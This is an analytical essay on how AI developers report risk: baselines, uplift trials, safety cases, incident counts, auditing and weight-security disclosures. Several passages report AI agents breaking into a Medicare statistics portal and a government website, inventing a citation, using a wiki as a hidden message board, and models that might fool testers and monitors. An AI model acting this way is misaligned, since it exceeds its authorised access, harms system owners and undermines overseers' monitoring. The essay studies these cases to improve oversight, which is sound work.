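More testing lowers the bound, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. Three million clean trials would lower it to one in a million, and a computer could run that many. But this would still be a bound on the filter's failures, not on harm, because some people who get past a filter will do nothing dangerous and others will try to cause harm and fail.

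### A 60 per cent cut that doubles the risk

A developer can also truthfully report that it has reduced risk when the risk to the public has gone up. Suppose, in another invented example, that an old model carries 2 units of risk. Its replacement would carry 10 units without safeguards and carries 4 with them. The developer can report that its safeguards cut risk by 60 per cent, since (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6. But the risk to the public has doubled, from 2 units to 4.

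The 60 per cent is correct, and a customer might well want to know how much the safeguards reduce risk. But the percentage can rise as the unprotected model becomes more dangerous. If a later model carried 100 units of risk unprotected and 20 protected, the developer could report an 80 per cent cut while the public faced ten times the original risk. Readers need to see the old model's risk as well as both figures for the new one.

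Another baseline is the risk that competitors' models already pose. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers could use that one, so the developer might argue that its own model adds almost no risk. But if every company argued this, none would take responsibility for the total risk. In its February report, Anthropic commits to assessing both how much risk its models add beyond that from other developers' models and how much risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices.

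### Trials of whether AI helps people do harm

A randomised controlled trial can supply the missing comparison for one step towards a catastrophe. Luca Righetti proposed testing whether AI could help non-experts build a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, reports a large trial on a safer version of that question. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

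Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The trial was too small to show that the models were harmless, though a developer could present it as proof that they were. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have seriously hindered people or more than doubled their chances of success.

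The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

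AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. Answering questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out, so both results can be correct, and a company could cite whichever suited it.

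Participants in the laboratory were hindered by wrong materials and methods as well as by clumsiness. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines their notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA fragments, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used fragments and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded at the hands-on stage, a rate of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if all 56 are counted as having started with the right materials.

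Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find that AI helps more. Their analysis appeared more than 14 months after the trial ended, so even a careful study can describe models that developers have already replaced.

The trial also didn't measure the effect of safeguards, because the models ran without their safety classifiers. Measuring it would require a third group that used the models with the classifiers on.

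| Groups compared | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Unprotected AI and internet only | How much the AI adds to people's abilities |
| Unprotected AI and protected AI | How much of that the safeguards remove |
| Protected AI and internet only | How much remains |

Even with all three groups, researchers would still need to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how many would complete the steps the trial left out. Hong and colleagues, for example, left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

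### Safety cases and risk reports

A developer can write a safety case without the missing baseline, because it has to argue that risk is low enough, not that risk has fallen. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The method is common in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Developers break a main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each, so that critics can focus on the weakest claim. The paper draws on those industries' experience to rethink how AI researchers write safety cases, and works through an example about models that conceal their aims and could help with weapons.

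Anthropic's August risk report has a similar structure. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

How the claims in a safety case fit together can matter as much as the evidence for each. A developer can make the case look stronger by treating safeguards as independent when the same weakness would defeat several of them. Suppose a disaster requires a model to have a dangerous aim, hide it from testers and then get past the company's monitoring. With an invented 10 per cent chance for each step, the total risk is 0.1 per cent if the steps are independent. But a model that can fool the testers might also fool the monitors. If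 it always did, monitoring would offer no protection and the risk would be 1 per cent.

A risk report can also reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research as "very low", which relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

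For the August report, METR saw an unredacted version and much more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such thresholds are getting harder to apply because Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability no longer register improvements, according to The Next Web. Most readers have far less evidence than METR did. GovAI points out that risk reports make companies more transparent but still rely largely on what companies choose to report about themselves.

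### Why better detection looks like worse behaviour

Incidents are the closest thing AI has to an emissions inventory, because they are things that actually happened. But the published number also depends on how hard a company looks and how much it discloses:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

The figures below are invented.

| | Actual incidents | Detected | Disclosed | Reported |
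|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open developer, first year | 100 | 20% | 100% | 20 |
| Open developer, second year | 50 | 80% | 100% | 40 |
| Secretive rival, second year | 200 | 10% | 25% | 5 |

The open developer halved its incidents, but the number it reported doubled because it got better at finding them. That year, its rival had four times as many incidents but reported one-eighth as many. Ranking the two by reported incidents would favor the rival because it did less to find its incidents.

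OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most occurred in May or June, but the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. If the cases were plotted by disclosure date, the agents would appear to have got worse in the autumn. Plotting them by the date they happened would suggest an improvement since June, which could be just as misleading because OpenAI may not have found all the later cases yet. The company has also extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, so its next count could rise even if its agents behave better.

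The total also depends on what counts as one case. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one case in which a model left itself notes 27 times about not being subservient, and another in which a model invented a web citation. Each adds one to the total, as does an agent breaking into a government website. A company that wanted a lower total could merge similar cases or describe some as ordinary software faults.

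OpenAI's disclosure scheme is voluntary, so the company can also leave cases out. It committed to the scheme after outsiders revealed that its agents were using a German wiki page as a message board. OpenAI points out that the industry has no standard for such disclosures, and it wants to develop one with other companies and regulators. It deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing cases that it could have withheld.

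A company can make its incident count easier to interpret by saying how widely it searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. That search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

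The wider search is reassuring, but dividing the four cases by 481 million transcripts wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of risk, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. The four cases also weren't independent, since they all arose from a setup mistake in the same outside partner's tests.

### The Medicare breach

An outcome report can be wrong because nobody has noticed the outcome yet. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

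| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the Medicare agency keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
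| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had viewed patients' records. Still, an honest incident report at the end of June would have omitted the breach, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. An Australian government report at the end of August would have omitted it too, although OpenAI knew by then.

Legal deadlines would shorten only part of this delay. California's 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents, for example, starts when a developer discovers one. A similar rule in Australia could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but only earlier detection could have shortened the 54 days before that.

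### What aviation does differently

Aviation regulators have long tried not to penalise people for being honest about mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, the space agency, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate them, generally won't fine someone or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

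NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. The public reports don't identify airlines, so readers can't use them to rank airlines either. The system is for finding hazards, which doesn't require an accurate count.

A similar system for AI could encourage staff to report near misses, but serious incidents could still go uncounted. Aviation has a fairly reliable count of its worst outcomes alongside the confidential reports because a plane crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI agent can break into a website without the owner noticing. The reporter would also often be a company rather than an individual pilot, and broad protection might let a company escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it in time. Protection would make more sense for employees and for near misses reported promptly than for a company that waits a month to tell a victim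 about a breach.

### Should developers have to demonstrate a reduction?

One view is that AI developers should aim to demonstrate that they have reduced risk, however hard that is. Installed filters may not be running, and test scores can improve while behaviour gets worse, so neither can safely replace evidence about harm. Drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a medicine, and they would run fewer if regulators accepted a list of ingredients instead. A similar expectation could push AI developers to pay for larger trials and better incident data. Hong and colleagues argue for continuous testing of how people use AI in physical settings, because models' scores on biology questions may overstate how much the models help in a laboratory.

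It is reasonable to ask an AI developer to demonstrate that it has reduced the risk of frequent harms. Fraud and bad medical advice happen often enough for a company to compare users who have a new safeguard with users who don't.

The opposing view is that the demonstration would come too late for rare catastrophes. The zero-failure calculation can also be applied to years, if the risk stays constant and each year is independent. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual risk above about 26 per cent. Ruling out an annual risk above 1 per cent at the same confidence level would take 299 years, and developers often replace their models within a year. If regulators insisted on a figure, companies might invent a precise one or concentrate on harms that are easy to count. Some precautions, such as locking up laboratories' smallpox samples, are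 also sensible without a trial.

This second argument seems right about catastrophes, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do when it can't show that the risk is low. In industries that use safety cases, the operator normally has to make a convincing case before it can start work. The Seoul signatories similarly agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. In February, Anthropic instead defended its continued work by arguing that the risks were low and that the work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do good. Outsiders can't check that calculation unless the company puts the risks in terms they can weigh against the benefits.

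## Which combination of reports is hardest to game?

A set of reports is hardest to game when manipulating one figure makes another look worse. For example, a company that stops looking for break-ins will report fewer, but it will also miss more of the mock break-ins that an outside tester stages. No combination prevents all gaming, and even accurate reports may not change anyone's behavior.

### Why rewarding one task can harm another

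*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of its examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Their model shows how the opponents could be right even if the tests are accurate. In simplified form, ignoring errors in measurement:

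best reward for the measured task = its value − (value of the unmeasured task × crowding out)

The values are what one more hour on each task is worth. Crowding out is the number of hours people take from unmeasured tasks for each extra hour they spend on measured ones.

Suppose the people who run a public scorecard reward companies for describing their safeguards but can't tell whether the companies look for gaps in them. In invented units, an hour of describing is worth 2 and an hour of looking for gaps is worth 5. If each extra hour of describing takes half an hour away from looking, the best reward for an hour of describing is 2 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the scorers would do better not to reward descriptions at all. If it takes away only 0.2 hours, the best reward is 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1. If writing the descriptions helps staff notice gaps, the best reward is above 2.

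In an extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how carefully the builder works. If careful work is essential and the builder doesn't mind how the hours are split between speed and care, any bonus for speed will draw all the effort to speed, so Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed fee is better. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that people will do some work willingly without a bonus. That might be true at an AI company whose staff care about safety, but it might not be at one under heavy pressure to release its next model.

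Risk reduction is hard to measure, so a scorecard that gives large rewards for safeguards and test scores could draw effort away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that, besides changing the reward, an employer can restrict competing activities or give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could similarly have one team improve its filter's success rate and another look for traffic that never reaches the filter.

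### Regulating technology, performance or management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three types of rule. The type that suits an industry depends largely on how similar its firms are and how easily the government can measure results.

| Type of rule | What it requires | Where it works well | Closest AI report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Particular equipment or steps | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | List of safeguards |
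| Performance-based | A particular result | The government can measure the result, or something closely tied to it | Demonstrated risk reduction, or evaluation results that track real harm |
| Management-based | Analysing hazards and planning how to control them | Firms differ and results are hard to measure | Safety framework |

Advanced AI fits the last row best. A law requiring a particular filter could soon be out of date, and nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. Safety frameworks are a sensible response, but experience in other industries shows how they can fail.

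American food processors have to identify the points where food could become contaminated, set limits for each and monitor them. In the early years of these rules, the Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year. In about half of the inspections, the production line the inspector had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still didn't comply.

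Government inspectors were on site continuously at meat and poultry plants, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. An AI regulator with plenty of staff could have the same problem if few of them understood the models.

Requiring firms to carry out their plans can also discourage them from planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, planning gives a firm a 10 per cent chance of discovering a way to gain $1 million, so it is worth $100,000 before its cost. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance of discovering a problem that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to −$100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. An AI company could likewise avoid a test that might oblige it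 to delay a release. Regulators therefore need to require companies to look for hazards as well as respond to those they find.

Planning can still help when a firm's interests overlap with the public's. Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. However, the facilities were describing their own behaviour and could choose projects that saved them money. Safeguards that slow down a product launch don't offer firms that saving.

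For meat and poultry, the Department of Agriculture combined management plans with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which it checked by testing samples. Neither would be enough alone. Inspectors can test only a few samples, and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive, but the tests provide evidence that doesn't come from the firm's paperwork. Outside evaluations could provide similar independent evidence for AI safety frameworks.

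### Duties of conduct and duties of result

Lawyers distinguish between duties of conduct and duties of result. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied this distinction to climate treaties in its 2025 advisory opinion. Under a duty of conduct, a country must use all the means at its disposal to pursue a goal, but it doesn't break the law if it makes a proper effort and fails. Under a duty of result, it breaks the law if it doesn't achieve the required result.

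These categories don't correspond to action reports and outcome reports. Submitting a climate pledge is an action, for example, but the Court considers it a duty of result because a country either submits one or doesn't. The Court also considers developed countries' duty under the UNFCCC to adopt climate policies a duty of result, but it added that adopting a policy "as a mere formality" isn't enough, because the policy has to be able to achieve its goal.

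The Court also found that each country's pledge must reflect its "highest possible ambition" and that together the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The reviewers under the Paris Agreement can't judge whether a pledge is adequate, so a country could pass its review with a pledge that falls short of the Court's standard.

For an AI company, a promise to publish a safety framework is a duty of result that anyone can check. A promise to prevent the theft of model weights could be a duty of result or a duty of conduct. If it were a duty of result, keeping it would depend partly on luck, since a careful company could still suffer a theft and a careless one might not. If it were a duty of conduct, the company would need evidence that it did everything it reasonably could. It would have to report how strict its safeguards were and what they covered, because the absence of a theft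 wouldn't prove that it had met that standard.

### A laboratory test of pledge and review

Better reports could make little difference if nobody acts on them. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg used a game with 195 students in Germany to test whether review changes behaviour.

The students played in groups of five. Each had five black chips worth €0.10 and 15 red chips worth €1, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" cost each player €20. Above 50, the chance of catastrophe was:

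chance = (100 − chips contributed) ÷ 50

Each chip above 50 therefore lowered the chance by 2 percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. Including the €0.05 payment, a player who gave up a €1 red chip got back €0.45 on average, while the group gained €2.25 in total. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each player had a reason to keep their own chips.

Each group chose a target, then the players announced pledges and contributed in two stages. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. In three versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. A fourth version had no grades.

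In every version, average pledges fell short of the targets and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Review mostly raised what players promised. When players knew that grading would take place after the pledges or at the end, they proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than in the version without grades. Pledges also rose, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

Grading after the pledges or between the two stages had no statistically significant effect on contributions. Grading at the end raised them by 19 per cent, which would reduce the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. But this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.112), with just ten groups in each of the two versions.

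| Group's total contribution | Groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Average number of free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 chips or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

The groups that failed completely had pledged an average of 74.5 chips, so a high pledge was poor evidence of a high contribution. Players often contributed less after seeing someone else free-ride, which here means contributing five or fewer chips in the first stage.

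The grades also depended on when they were given. When players could see only pledges, higher pledges earned better grades. At the end, when they could also see contributions, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had contributed the same amount but pledged less. Reviewing AI companies soon after they sign a commitment could reward the most generous promises.

A small game can't predict how governments or companies will behave. The students lost nothing by getting bad grades, whereas a company could lose customers or staff. But the students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, which reviewers of climate or AI reports can't. Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review did harm. They recommend keeping it and adding other measures, such as agreements on particular gases and industries.

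### A full report on protecting model weights

Model weight security is a good worked example because someone who stole the weights could have a powerful model without its safeguards, and because the companies in the White House study published so little about how they protect them. A company could meet all three indicators Wang and colleagues used for this commitment without publishing evidence that its defences work.

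The company and figures below are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Gaming it blocks | Gaming that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Nobody can copy weights without approval from two other people | Vague claims of "strong security" | Choosing a safeguard that sounds stronger than it is |
| Status and coverage | In force since June on 18 of the 20 systems that store weights; planned for the other two | Presenting plans as working safeguards, or hiding exceptions | Leaving a system off the list |
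| Test and method | In July, outside testers with an ordinary employee's account had ten days to copy a dummy file from each system; they succeeded on 3 of 20 | Relying on a rule that exists only on paper | Hiring weak testers or warning staff about the test |
| Outcome indicator | No known unauthorised copies of weights this year; monitoring noticed 15 of the 20 test attempts | Keeping the count low by not looking | Tuning the monitoring to notice only the testers' methods |
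| Baseline | In January, the same test succeeded on 12 of 20; the company gave the auditor the result before adding the safeguard | Choosing a flattering starting point later | Leaving security weak until after the first test |
| Recalculation rule | If the method changes, report old and new results side by side; if the list of systems changes, correct earlier years | Presenting a change in measurement as progress | Disputing which changes matter |
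| Who checked | An audit firm compared the list of systems with network records; a different firm ran the tests | Marking one's own work | Choosing a lenient auditor |

The coverage figure changes how a reader should interpret the test. Suppose the testers succeeded on both unprotected systems and on one of the 18 protected ones. A company that reported only the protected systems could claim an attack success rate of 5.6 per cent, when the rate across all 20 was 15 per cent.

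The testers' success rate fell from 60 per cent in January to 15 per cent. This is good evidence that the company's defences against that kind of attack improved, but it doesn't mean that the risk of theft fell by three-quarters. Real thieves might have more time or better tools, or they might bribe an administrator.

Like any incident count, the number of known thefts depends on how hard the company looks, and the staged attempts help readers judge that. If real thieves behaved like the testers, the monitoring would miss about a quarter of their attempts. The company could keep the count at zero by weakening its monitoring, but it would then notice a smaller share of the staged attempts.

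The definition of an incident matters too. A pre-signature version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* treats unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that heading, a company wouldn't have to report a stolen model that had not yet hurt anyone. The outcome indicator in the example counts the theft itself, which gives people a chance to respond before the thief uses the model.

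The recalculation rule matters when testers improve. Suppose that a year later, the old method works on 2 of the 20 systems, down from 3, and a stronger new method works on 6. If the company published only the new result, its security would seem to have got worse. Publishing only the old result would lead readers to underestimate what a current attacker could do. Readers need both figures, and the 6 becomes the baseline for future tests with the new method.

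Even an honest entry can't prevent the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. If investors and regulators care only about the weights, the company may spend less on protecting the research secrets that would help a rival build a similar model. Adding another entry would help, but some valuable work will always lack a good measure.

### Who should check?

| Checker | What it can establish | Main weakness |
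|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers, as under the Paris Agreement | Whether a report is complete and consistent | They may not judge whether the indicators or actions are adequate |
| Regulator | Whether a company has obeyed the law | It may lack expertise or staff |
| Independent auditor | Whether the company did what it reported | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Outside tester | Whether a safeguard withstands a particular attack | The tester may need the company's help and can try only some attacks |

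An auditor and a tester complement each other because they can catch different problems. In the worked example, the auditor can find a system missing from the list, and the tester can find that a safeguard on the list doesn't work. A regulator can then punish false reports, which neither of them has the power to do.

From 2028, Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The Illinois law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The earlier version of the bill prohibited the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer from making payment depend on the result.

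Those rules should help, but the developer still chooses the firm and could hire a more agreeable one the next year. Coglianese and Lazer expect that auditors who want to please their clients will be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. A regulator could counter this by repeating a random sample of the audits.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift towards requiring companies to show that their processes are "actually operating as intended". This resembles the more demanding kind of audit report, which covers how controls worked over a period. But it is still a compliance review, because under the bill the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

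Employees can catch things that auditors miss. One critic of the food rules warned that without whistleblower protection, firms had little reason not to falsify their records. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, update employees monthly on their reports and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors.

### Security, cost, liability and box-ticking

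Publishing the full example entry could help thieves, because it would reveal that two systems lack the new safeguard. The company could instead give the full entry to the auditor and regulator, and publish the totals once it has fixed the gap. Similarly, under the Illinois bill, auditors can see unredacted documents, and the public gets a redacted audit report with a description of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as security allows.

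Auditors could leak secrets too, so the bill lets developers restrict their note-taking and require them to work on site. This is reasonable for details of how model weights are secured, but a developer could also use the restrictions to make an audit less thorough. Auditors should report any limits that affected their work.

Testing and auditing every safeguard would be expensive, especially for small companies. The bill requires audits only of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. To limit the expense, companies could reserve full entries for the few commitments where failure would be most serious. Coglianese and Lazer point out that voluntary audits can save regulators money by helping them decide where to focus inspections, because firms that decline audits may be riskier.

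A company might also worry that an honest record of failures will become evidence against it. Firms had the same concern about environmental audits, and the American government tried to reassure them that it generally wouldn't use audit documents against them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois AI law, and private individuals have no right to sue under it. The law also protects a company's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then admit to serious negligence without consequences.

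The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. A company can fill in all seven fields as a formality, and the food inspections show that firms can keep records without having an adequate plan. More detailed rules don't necessarily help. Coglianese and Lazer warn that very specific rules take away the flexibility that makes management-based regulation useful, while vague ones are hard to enforce. A reasonable compromise is to let the company choose its safeguards but give it less control over how they are tested, because getting a good result against a competent attacker is harder than writing a procedure that nobody follows.

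### What recent proposals ask for

Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want the public to be able to verify the company's disclosures. For weight security, specifying the evidence would mean agreeing on something like the staged theft before companies sign, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether "limited access" was enough.

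Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law requires developers to explain material changes to their frameworks within 30 days and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. According to Morrison Foerster, large developers must publish these summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies and track changes.

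The bill's list of topics for a safety framework includes weight security, thresholds and outside assessments of whether safeguards work, but not a baseline fixed in advance or a rule for recalculating earlier results. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had tested its safeguards but couldn't tell whether they had improved.
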